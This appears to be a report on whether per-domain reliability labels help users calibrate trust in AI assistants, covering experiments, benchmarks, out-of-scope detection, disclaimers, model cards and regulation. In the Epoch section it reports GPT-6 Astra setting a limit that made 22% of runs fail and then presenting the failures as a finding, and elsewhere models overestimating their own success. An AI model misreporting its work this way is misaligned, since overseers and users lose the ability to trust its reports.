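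If the shop owner takes ibuprofen for a week and feels fine, she has not learned that the advice was right, because most people who take a small risk come to no harm. If she does fall ill, she may blame a virus. The result of a pension decision may take decades to appear, and it will depend on markets as well as the advice. A job application could be rejected because of the letter the AI helped write or because another candidate was stronger. If the shop owner leaves her husband, she will never know how the marriage would have gone.

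Code is different because she can run it. When answers can be checked quickly, developers can easily train on the task and users can easily learn how reliable the assistant is. She therefore gets clear evidence in the domains where the assistant is likely to be strong and almost none where it is likely to be weak, so her general opinion of it will rest mostly on its likely strengths.

Neither experiment reproduces this situation. Biswas and colleagues varied accuracy by domain but showed the correct answer in every domain, while Jones and colleagues varied the feedback but gave each adviser the same accuracy on every topic. A closer test would give people feedback in a domain where the AI is strong but not in one where it is weak, then measure how much wrong advice they follow in the weak domain. On the existing evidence, reliance in the weak domain would probably start and stay high, whether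 or not the AI's successes in the strong domain raised it further.

### Does a wider range of abilities raise trust?

People might trust a general-purpose assistant because it can do many things, even before they have checked its answers. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested this on 270 American Reddit users. A browser extension placed an AI assistant beside a Reddit post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some participants it only summarised the post. For others it also tagged the topic and checked the facts, and a label on the panel gave the number of functions. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

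Participants whose assistant had three functions saw it as more versatile, but not reliably as more intelligent, competent, honest or concerned for their interests. The explanation made no reliable difference to any of these judgements. The extra functions had a small positive estimated effect on perceived competence, and the experiment could not rule out a modest real effect.

This result is consistent with the carry-over in the three-task experiment. Mao and colleagues changed what the assistant appeared able to do, but participants had no evidence of how well it did those things. Biswas and colleagues gave people ten marked answers per task, but a 60-point difference in accuracy still moved their starting belief about the next task by only about 5 points. In both experiments, people's opinions were linked to each other far more strongly than to anything the researchers varied. Reddit users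 who thought the assistant was versatile also tended to think it was intelligent, whichever version they had seen.

The Reddit experiment covers a single encounter with one post and recorded ratings, not whether anybody acted on the assistant's output, so it doesn't show that versatility is harmless over months of use. But it suggests that listing what an assistant can do is a poor way to raise or lower people's trust in it.

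### What a disclosure has to overcome

A per-domain accuracy figure could in principle correct a person's trust, which personal experience does slowly or not at all. Consider again the person who believes that the AI is 70% accurate and gives that belief the weight of ten past answers. Ten real answers from a domain where the AI is 30% accurate should bring her estimate to 50%. A label reporting 30% accuracy on 500 test questions should bring it to 31% at once, if she trusts the label fully and the test resembles her own questions. She would also see the label before her first question, when she expects nearly the same accuracy in every domain.

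If the evidence warrants lowering a belief from 70% to 31%, people who move only half as far would stop at around 50%. A change in belief also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Biswas and colleagues measured the link between people's belief and how often they hand questions to the AI. If that link also held for labels, someone who lets the AI answer 60% of her questions would still let it answer about 41% after her belief fell to 31%, and about half if it fell only to 50%. Nobody in these experiments saw a label, so the real response could be stronger or weaker. A low figure for one domain may also lower trust in the others.

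A label may also influence people less than the answer it accompanies. In Experiment 3, the one-line hint that Jones and colleagues used in place of a conversation persuaded people 17% of the time, compared with 42% for the conversation. A reliability label is a single line too, and the shop owner would read it beside several fluent paragraphs about her back pain. She can raise any doubts with the assistant and get a reply, which the label can't give her.

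Finally, she would have to take the figure on trust. She could compare a coding label with her own experience within a few weeks, but she cannot do that with a label for combining medicines. She needs that label because she cannot judge the answers herself, and for the same reason she cannot check it. If the assistant's true accuracy there were 68% and the label showed 95%, she probably would not notice the error in daily use.

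## Where does a per-domain reliability figure come from?

To give users a reliability figure for each domain, a developer divides questions into domains, tests the system in each, sorts each incoming question into a domain, displays that domain's figure, and replaces the figures when the system changes. A mistake at any step can give the shop owner a wrong figure for a question about combining medicines. She cannot check it, so it has to be right before she sees it.

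### Drawing the boundaries

School subjects are too broad to use as domains, as the tests on Colombian law showed. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance differed greatly even between tasks built from the same dataset, and it advises developers to validate a model for each task. Even a domain like "combining medicines" may need splitting, since an assistant could handle common painkillers well and rare heart drugs badly.

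A developer could set the domain boundaries by training a decision tree to predict which questions the system gets wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates every question from 0 to 5 on 19 kinds of demand, such as how much knowledge of natural science it requires, without sorting questions by topic. For each kind of demand, researchers fit a curve to a model's success rate at each level and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

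Scales like these can cover any written question, but they are hard to turn into a label. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) profiles AI systems on eight capabilities and finds "semantic memory" among the strongest and "instrumental reasoning" among the weakest. To use such a profile, the shop owner would have to know which of the eight capabilities her ibuprofen question depends on.

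The boundaries are also getting harder to describe as models improve. The business professor Ethan Mollick writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the gaps in the newest models' abilities are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

### Testing each domain

A test score is an estimate, because another set of questions would have given a slightly different one. For a score p on n questions, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

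Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If an assistant scores 80% on 100 questions, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way, so its real accuracy could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. On 1,000 questions the margin is about 2.5 points. A precise figure for a narrow domain therefore requires many questions from that domain. A developer who splits 1,000 medical questions into ten groups of 100 gets ten narrower labels, each with about three times the margin of the original. If one group scores 80% and another 85%, the difference may be due to chance.

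Real tests can have far fewer tasks per domain. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consultancy SemiAnalysis spread the benchmark's 206 tasks over 11 domains. That is about 19 tasks each, so an 80% pass rate in one domain would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points. SemiAnalysis also chose the domains for their economic value to AI's heaviest users, so they include subjects the shop owner will never ask about, such as chip design and quantitative trading.

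The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. It assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask, that the test is sound and that the grading is correct. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed and found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

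A reliability figure also depends on how the tester runs the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with a different adapter, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). A figure for the shop owner would have to come from tests of the product she uses, with the same tools and settings.

Grading is the bottleneck for medical labels because an answer can be accurate and still leave out the fact that matters. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), AI judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at identifying medical answers that clinicians had marked as incomplete, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with the judges' help, clinicians would still have to read more than 90% of all the answers. A developer who wants 1,000 graded answers on combining medicines would probably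 have to pay clinicians to read nearly all of them.

### Why a benchmark rank is not a reliability figure

Developers already have plenty of benchmark results that they could turn into reliability labels. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also publishes versions for single domains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These scores could help someone choose a model for coding, but they don't measure how often its code will work.

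Two models with similar scores on the index can also perform differently at real work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index in November 2026, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared them on hand-graded tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A label calculated from the index would have given both leaders about the same figure. However, Epoch's October round used only 11 tasks, so the gap could shrink or grow with a different selection.

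Even the hand-graded percentage measures the share of items on a grading checklist that the output satisfied, not the share of work that a user could rely on. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes that score as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work from a human. Someone who saw "65%" on a label would expect about two in three results to be usable, but none of these were. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

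Epoch had also dropped a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. That makes sense for tracking progress, but an average over the remaining tasks understates how well the model does across all of Epoch's work. For a label, the developer would have to include easy tasks in proportion to how often users ask for them.

### Sorting the question and showing the figure

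Software has to decide which figure applies to each question, but many questions belong to several domains. Suppose the shop owner asks the assistant to add a note to a product page about whether customers on blood thinners can use her herbal balm. If the system classifies this as coding, she will see "94%" above an answer whose main danger is medical. *RouteAlign* (2026), a method for choosing between models, gives each task a mixture of capabilities and a difficulty level instead of a single topic. A label could use the same kind of profile and show the lowest figure among the domains involved.

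The developer must also decide what to print beside the percentage. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026), a report by the company SinapisAI, describes a system that needs less testing because it predicts a model's scores in some domains from its scores in others. The system's profiles separate measured scores from predicted ones and record the model version. Without that distinction on the label, the shop owner could mistake an estimate from neighbouring domains for the result of a test on medicines. A fuller label might read "68% of 400 test questions, give or take 5 points, tested in October".

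SinapisAI's system requires fresh evidence for each new revision of a model, and the old profile still describes only the old revision. Agents' results change quickly enough to justify this. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid freelance projects that AI agents complete as well as a professional. When the index was released, the best agent managed 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts a later agent, Fable 5, at 15.8%. The two results were eight months apart, according to The Decoder. The later agents also had better software around them, so a label can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

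A developer also can't simply raise every figure at each release, and has to repeat the test instead. If Epoch's October and November rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's Fable line rose by 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while the score of OpenAI's Astra line stayed at 65%.

### One method in detail: capability profiles from votes

*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, March 2026) uses data from Chatbot Arena instead of graded tests. Chatbot Arena users type a prompt, receive answers from two language models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie.

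The first stage sorts the prompts into types. A sentence encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. A second program shortens the lists, and a clustering algorithm then divides the prompts into 30 groups, assigning each prompt to the group with the nearest centre. Very small groups merge into the nearest large one, and frequent keywords can supply a name for each group. Only the number of domains has to be chosen in advance.

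The second stage counts votes:

Win rate = comparisons the model won in a group ÷ all its comparisons in that group

Tie rate = comparisons that ended in a tie in a group ÷ all comparisons in that group

A model's capability profile consists of its 30 win rates. The tie rate serves as a risk cue, on the assumption that frequent ties indicate disagreement or ambiguity.

When a user sends a request, the system shows her the predicted task type and lets her correct it. It then picks the model with the highest win rate for that type. If the tie rate is above a set threshold, it adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model that checks the first. It also shows her the win rate and tie rate behind its choice.

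The votes measure which answer people prefer, which may not be the correct one. In one hypothetical case, two models both answer coding prompts correctly nearly every time, so 60% of votes are ties and each model wins 20%. The profile then lists each model's capability as 20%, and the tie rate may trigger a safeguard. In another hypothetical case, on prompts about medicines, one model gives confident, wrong reassurance while the other gives a correct but hedged answer. The reassuring model wins 70% of votes and only 5% are ties, so the system recommends it and adds no safeguard.

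Gu describes the tie rate as a proxy for disagreement, not a measure of true difficulty, and warns that high win rates can lead people to over-rely on a model. Gu proposes disclosing a model's limitations and showing more cautious strategies whenever the tie rate passes the threshold, which it would not do in the medicines case.

To check whether the task types carry information, Gu trained a simple statistical model to predict how each vote would go. It was right 54.8% of the time with the prompt's type and 54.1% without it. The types also slightly improved predictions of a prompt's difficulty on a ten-point scale, reducing the typical error from about 1.60 points to 1.57.

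The vote prediction provides little evidence about the capability profiles in any case. The statistical model received the two competitors' identities, the type of task and the difference between the two answers as separate inputs, with none combining a competitor with a task type. It could learn that ties are common on a certain type of prompt, but not that a given model is better at code than at medicine.

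The profiles also need a lot of data. Twenty models and 30 types make 600 win rates. Each comparison counts for two models, so 30,000 comparisons would supply only about 100 per win rate, which leaves a margin of error of around 10 points for a win rate near 50%.

Gu did not run a user study, so nobody knows whether people who see these cues choose better. If they mistook a win rate for an accuracy rate, they could choose worse.

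### When there is no agreed right answer

If the shop owner asks whether to leave her husband, a developer has no correct answer to grade the response against. Test builders usually remove such questions. *LivingArena* (2026), in which language models write test questions for one another, allows only questions with a unique, verifiable answer and excludes ones like "Which is better?" The exam questions in a benchmark described below leave out moral disputes and moral scenarios. High scores on tests like these are therefore no evidence that a model gives good advice about a marriage.

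A developer can truthfully label this domain "not validated", but cannot give a reliability percentage, because any percentage would measure something other than reliability. It could report how often users like the advice, but people may like advice that harms them. It could report how often the advice agrees with a panel of experts, but the experts may disagree. If five marriage counsellors split three to two, even the best advice by this measure agrees with only 60% of them, and a "60%" label would make it look poor.

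Some parts of the question do have answers, such as how the local courts divide a house or how long a divorce takes, and a developer could test the assistant on those. The label would have to appear beside the factual part of the reply, since a reader who saw "family law: 85%" above the whole reply might apply it to the advice to leave.

"Not validated" can also mean two different things. For combining medicines, it may mean that nobody has run the test yet, and the shop owner might sensibly wait for a figure that could appear next month. For the marriage question, no test could produce a figure, so the two cases call for different wording.

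### Detecting that a question is out of scope

Software can warn users that a question is out of scope without giving a reliability percentage, but it must be able to recognise such questions. The simplest version works from a written list of topics. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit their results to the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures. Before the assistant searches its documents, a quick call to a language model classifies the message as on-topic or off-topic. If a question passes but the documents don't contain the answer, the assistant is instructed to say so and refer the user elsewhere.

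Such a detector can make two errors. It can miss an out-of-scope question, so the user gets no warning and may follow bad advice. It can also raise a false alarm on a question the system handles well, and the user may then reject good advice. A developer can eliminate misses by always warning or false alarms by never warning, but neither policy eliminates both.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured both. They used written instructions to turn language models into 21 single-purpose assistants, for jobs such as answering banking questions or scheduling medical appointments. They gave each assistant questions about its job and thousands of exam questions on unrelated subjects. The assistants had to refuse the unrelated questions, which requires the same judgement as showing a warning. The table applies the results for undisguised English questions to an imaginary 1,000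 questions, of which 100 are out of scope.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Out-of-scope questions refused | False alarms (of 900) | Misses (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95% | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 3 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 317 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 8% | 1 | 92 |

GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 caught almost the same share of out-of-scope questions, but more than three-quarters of GPT-4o mini's refusals would be false alarms. Users who saw so many false alarms would have good reason to ignore all the warnings. The two larger commercial models did well on both measures, and newer models have since replaced them.

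That task was easy, however, because a university exam question looks nothing like a request to a bank. Questions near the boundary of a system's scope are harder. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested a drug-discovery agent on ten out-of-scope requests, including one to design a metal-organic framework, which is a porous material rather than a drug. The agent's replies were clear and relevant, but it seldom recognised that the type of molecule was outside its scope. A general assistant validated on the side effects of single medicines but not of combinations would face the same difficulty with every boundary question.

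Other detectors statistically estimate how much an input differs from a model's training text. In *AP-OOD* (2026), the best method averaged 0.87 with a small language model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With its threshold set to classify 95% of one kind of text correctly, it misclassified 56% of the other kind. These detectors also measure the wrong thing for a warning about validated competence. Large models are trained on a lot of text about ibuprofen, so the shop owner's question would look familiar even if nobody had ever tested the assistant on it.

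A developer could instead try to predict failure directly. Asking the model beforehand whether it will succeed is unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success on coding tasks. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on clinicians' past feedback about an assistant built into a medical centre's patient records. The classifier predicted, before the assistant replied, whether the clinician would give the reply a thumbs down. Across pairs of one rejected and one accepted reply, it ranked the rejected one as riskier 72% of the time. Its inputs included the clinician's role and department, and it did worse with the question alone.

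At a strict threshold, clinicians had rejected 88% of the replies that Unell and colleagues' classifier flagged, which might justify withholding an answer. At a loose threshold, the same classifier caught 99% of the rejected replies, which might be enough to trigger extra checks. But clinicians rejected about 39% of all rated replies in the test period, so flagging every rated reply would have been right about 39% of the time and caught all the rejected ones. The ratings also covered under 2% of all interactions, and clinicians can reject a correct reply because it doesn't suit their needs.

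Even a perfect detector would depend on its list of validated domains. If a developer had validated a general assistant only on coding, the warning would appear on every question outside coding, including the many that the assistant answers well. The shop owner would then learn little more from it than from a general disclaimer.

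## What do developers and regulators disclose by domain today?

Users of the main chat assistants mostly get a general disclaimer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have each carried a short warning near the message box that the assistant can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. None of the three products includes accuracy figures by subject as a standard feature.

AI companies treat subjects differently in their terms and usage policies. Google's terms of service tell users not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies to forbid using its products for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some news sites took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who leads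 OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed.

Under Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy, a company that uses Claude to advise the public on law, health care or finance must have a qualified professional review the output and must tell people that AI was involved.

These policies cover subjects where bad advice can do serious harm or where the law restricts who may give advice. The same rule would apply to an assistant that answered 99% of drug questions correctly and one that answered 60% correctly, so the shop owner could read every policy and still not know how good her assistant is on medicines.

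### Disclaimers inside the answers

An assistant can also include a caution in the answer itself, and models used to do this more often. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025 included disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. Each model answered 500 commonly searched questions, 100 in each of five categories, three times. A disclaimer counted only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count.

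By that definition, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model included a disclaimer. The average was 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

Those averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 average comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, and the other eight models must have averaged only a little over 1%. Most developers' models had therefore nearly stopped giving disclaimers a year before the overall average reached 1%.

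| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety and drug interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The shop owner's question belongs in the bottom row. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to about one in 300 answers to questions of that type, and the four models from 2025 added none in 1,200 answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers' policies may be cautious about emotionally sensitive subjects but underestimate the risks of errors about medicines. The count provides no evidence that the disclaimers marked the subjects where the models were weakest.

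The researchers also showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The models gave disclaimers more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones, and the more accurate models gave fewer (a correlation of −0.64). If developers were removing warnings because their models had become more accurate, that would be a crude form of capability disclosure, but we can't infer their reasons from the correlation. The paper's reported fall in the disclaimer rate for images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, is also doubtful. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type, so the average for the four 2025 models should be about 10%.

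The count has other limits as evidence of what users see. The researchers reached the models through the developers' programming interfaces, which leave out the standing warning in the chat window. They ran every test between February and April 2025, so the years in the figures are the models' release years, and all of those models are now out of date. The count also excludes advice to see a doctor, which matters because "ask a pharmacist before taking this" would help the shop owner more than "I am an AI".

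### System cards and model cards

Developers publish much more about each domain in system cards, the long documents released with new models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), for example, reported results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that the company grades against criteria written by doctors. The model's "thinking" version scored 46.2% on a subset that OpenAI chose for its difficulty. Like Epoch's checklist percentages, that figure is a share of the available points, not of correct answers.

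Much of the domain testing in system cards also concerns misuse. Developers measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they add safeguards if it scores high. These results cover some domains in great detail, but they don't help an ordinary user decide which answers to follow.

System cards grew out of the simpler model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that every trained model come with a short document giving its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. The paper took the out-of-scope heading from warning labels on food and toys, and one of its examples is a notice that a model is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens (word fragments). It also asked developers to report test results separately for different groups of people and conditions, because an average can hide a group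 for which the model does badly.

Many developers who publish model cards leave out the limitations section, the part most relevant to domain-specific disclosure. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Only about 17% had anything in the limitations section, while developers completed the training section most often. Hobbyists and students upload many of those models, so the figure is weak evidence about the largest companies. Still, limitations take more work to document than training, because a developer has to test a model to find out where it fails but can describe how she trained it from memory.

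### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) will require developers of "high-risk" systems to state how accurate those systems are. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 13, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must supply instructions for use that give the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy for which the provider tested and validated it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. Article 15 requires the instructions to state the metrics used to measure accuracy as well as the accuracy levels.

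A high-risk system usually has one narrow purpose, so its declared accuracy would work much like a domain label. A provider of software that detects skin cancer might have to report that the software does worse on dark skin than on light skin. But the Act sets no numerical minimum and prescribes no metric, so two providers could declare figures that nobody can compare.

The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation or professional who uses the system at work. A bank, for example, would receive the accuracy figures for its credit-scoring software. It would have to tell loan applicants that it uses such a system, but Article 13 does not require it to give them the figures.

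These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Whether the Act classifies an assistant as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider declares, and providers of general chat assistants tell users not to treat the assistants as a source of professional advice. An assistant therefore does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about ibuprofen. Developers of general-purpose models must separately describe the models' capabilities and limitations to the companies that build products on them. The Act gives the shop owner, who uses such a product, no right to a figure for its accuracy on medicines.

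### The American rule that ends this month

The United States came closer to requiring domain-specific disclosure, but only for software that hospitals and clinics use. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, sets certification standards for electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to the commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

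The list in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) starts with who built the tool and who funded it. The developer then states the tool's intended use, its intended patients and users, and whether it should inform, augment or replace a clinician's own management of a case. Under a separate heading, "cautioned out-of-scope use", the developer describes the tasks, situations or populations for which people should not use the tool. This text describes the tool in general, and the rule did not require a warning to appear when a particular patient fell outside the tool's scope.

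The rule also did not guarantee that the person using the tool would see the information. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) let each customer, typically a hospital, decide who could see the source attributes, where and when. It encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" Patients would learn about a tool's limits only if a clinician told them.

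ONC has now abolished the requirement in a final rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's procedural review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or meet the accompanying risk-management duties. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule. ONC had originally proposed, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but ONC kept its plan to "fully remove" the AI model-card requirements.

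Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified the change by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the medical-device regulator and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the medical-device regulator's review.

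The low opening rate is a good argument against the cards if they were meant to guide doctors on shift, but a poor one if they were meant to inform hospital committees, because a committee that reads a card once and rejects the tool protects every later patient. A better test would be how often the cards led hospitals to reject a tool or restrict its use.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and keep their own records of how a tool performs. Nonalgorithmic's example comes from a separate Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but after clinicians reviewed the cases, the approval rate was 84%. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI may have been passing doubtful cases to humans, so this isn't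 strictly an error rate, but a buyer would want to know it. A small clinic may lack both the bargaining power to demand such data and the staff to collect it.

### Labels for people who are not specialists

In a February letter objecting to ONC's proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label. But the card lists 31 attributes, which few people could take in at a glance. Researchers have tried to design something simpler.

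Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 interviewees a prototype based on the European energy labels for household appliances. It graded image-recognition models on accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use, and gave each a colour-coded overall score. Interviewees liked how quickly they could compare two models.

One interviewee thought "robustness" on the label meant that the model rarely hallucinated, when it meant resistance to deliberately altered images. Others could not work out how the separate measures produced the overall score, and one asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Fischer and colleagues concluded that the labels were too technical and confusing for non-experts and not detailed enough for experts. They recommended labels that people can customise, and one interviewee suggested a second page explaining the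 measures.

The study provides less evidence about the general public than that conclusion implies. Eleven of the 16 participants had built machine-learning models themselves, only one was a beginner, and nobody without any understanding of AI applied to take part. Some of the evidence that lay people would struggle came from technical people's guesses about them. The study also recorded opinions of the labels but not whether the labels led anyone to choose a better model.

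Two of its findings still matter for domain labels. Several interviewees wanted to know how good a model was for a particular application, which the prototype did not show. They also gave energy use more weight after seeing it on the label than they had when describing their needs earlier in the interview. A developer who publishes a figure for coding but none for medicines may likewise direct users' attention to coding.

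Interviewees disagreed about who should issue such labels. Many wanted a central, independent authority, but nearly half worried about bias, bribery or companies gaming the process. One AI developer said he would rather test the models himself.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that model cards are unsuitable for the public because developers write them and concentrate on technical performance. In October they released an independent alternative, an "AI nutrition label" that summarises how a model treats its users rather than how reliable it is in each domain. The label links to the underlying tests and transcripts.

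The scores come from six-turn conversations in which one language model plays a teenager or an adult talking to the model under test. A second language model then judges whether the tested model showed a good behaviour, such as helping a student reason towards a solution, or avoided a harmful one. The researchers applied 809 such measures to ten leading models, using 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. In a sample that human experts reviewed, a majority of the experts agreed with the automated judge 83.3% of the time. The reported agreement statistic implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement.

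ImpactBench reports results by domain, but its domains are parts of the user's life: psychological, physical and social. A high physical score would mean that the model consistently behaved in ways experts consider good for people's health, but it would not show how often the model answers drug questions correctly. An assistant could urge the shop owner to see a pharmacist, respect her right to decide, and still be wrong about which water tablets are dangerous with ibuprofen. If she saw "Physical: 80%" on a nutrition label, she could easily take it for the accuracy of the medical advice.

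## Do per-domain labels guide people better than one overall accuracy figure?

The simplest reliability figure for a general assistant would be a single number for everything it does. A developer could show it permanently beside the message box without defining domains or building software to sort questions into them. Per-domain labels take more work to produce, so they are worthwhile only if they help people decide better than the single number does. Few experiments have compared the two, and most of the evidence comes from studies that tested one or the other.

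### What an overall figure does

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 Americans read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. A random guess is right a third of the time. Each participant guessed on five transcripts, saw an AI's guess for each, and chose which guess to submit. The researchers picked transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and told about half of the participants that score before they chose.

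| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess (score hidden / shown) | Final accuracy (hidden / shown) | Change from own first guesses, in points (hidden / shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% / 14% | 26% / 25% | −5 / +0.4 |
| 40% | 24% / 17% | 38% / 44% | −2 / +2 |
| 60% | 25% / 23% | 48% / 46% | +10 / +10 |

Participants who didn't know how bad the weakest AI was gave final answers that were 5 points less accurate than their first guesses, while those who knew were as accurate at the end as at the start. The two groups finished with almost the same accuracy because the informed group happened to start lower, so the benefit appears only when each group's final answers are compared with its own first guesses.

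The score made no measurable difference for the best AI, seemingly because people already expected about that level of accuracy. Participants who hadn't seen the score estimated that the AI had got about three out of five right, whichever AI they had, so a score of 60% matched their expectations and lower scores fell short of them.

If the shop owner in the first section's example trusts a general assistant equally in both domains, and that trust already matches its average accuracy, a single overall figure would confirm her level of trust even though it is wrong for each domain.

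Participants also underused the best AI when they knew its accuracy. They could have scored 60% by submitting its guess every time, but they scored 46%. Their own first guesses were right about 37% of the time, but their average confidence in those guesses was about 60%. Someone who thinks she is right 60% of the time would see no advantage in an AI with the same accuracy. An accuracy figure corrects her opinion of the AI but not her overconfidence in her own guesses.

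### Choosing a system and choosing to rely on it

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 participants make 30 decisions each, ten on whether a skin photograph showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%.

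Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy figure for each system, either about 90% or about 65%. Every good system carried the high figure, but so did a third of the lemons, to represent systems that do well in tests and badly in use. How far the high figure could be trusted therefore depended on the number of lemons:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Systems showing about 90% | Good ones among those | Expected accuracy when picking one of them at random |
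|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 34% |

The figures did not measurably change how often people handed over a decision, but they did change which system people chose. Participants who saw the figures picked lemons less often, and got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was small and could have been chance. People should then have made every decision themselves, since the researchers expected them to be right about 55% of the time alone, but they still handed over about a third of their decisions.

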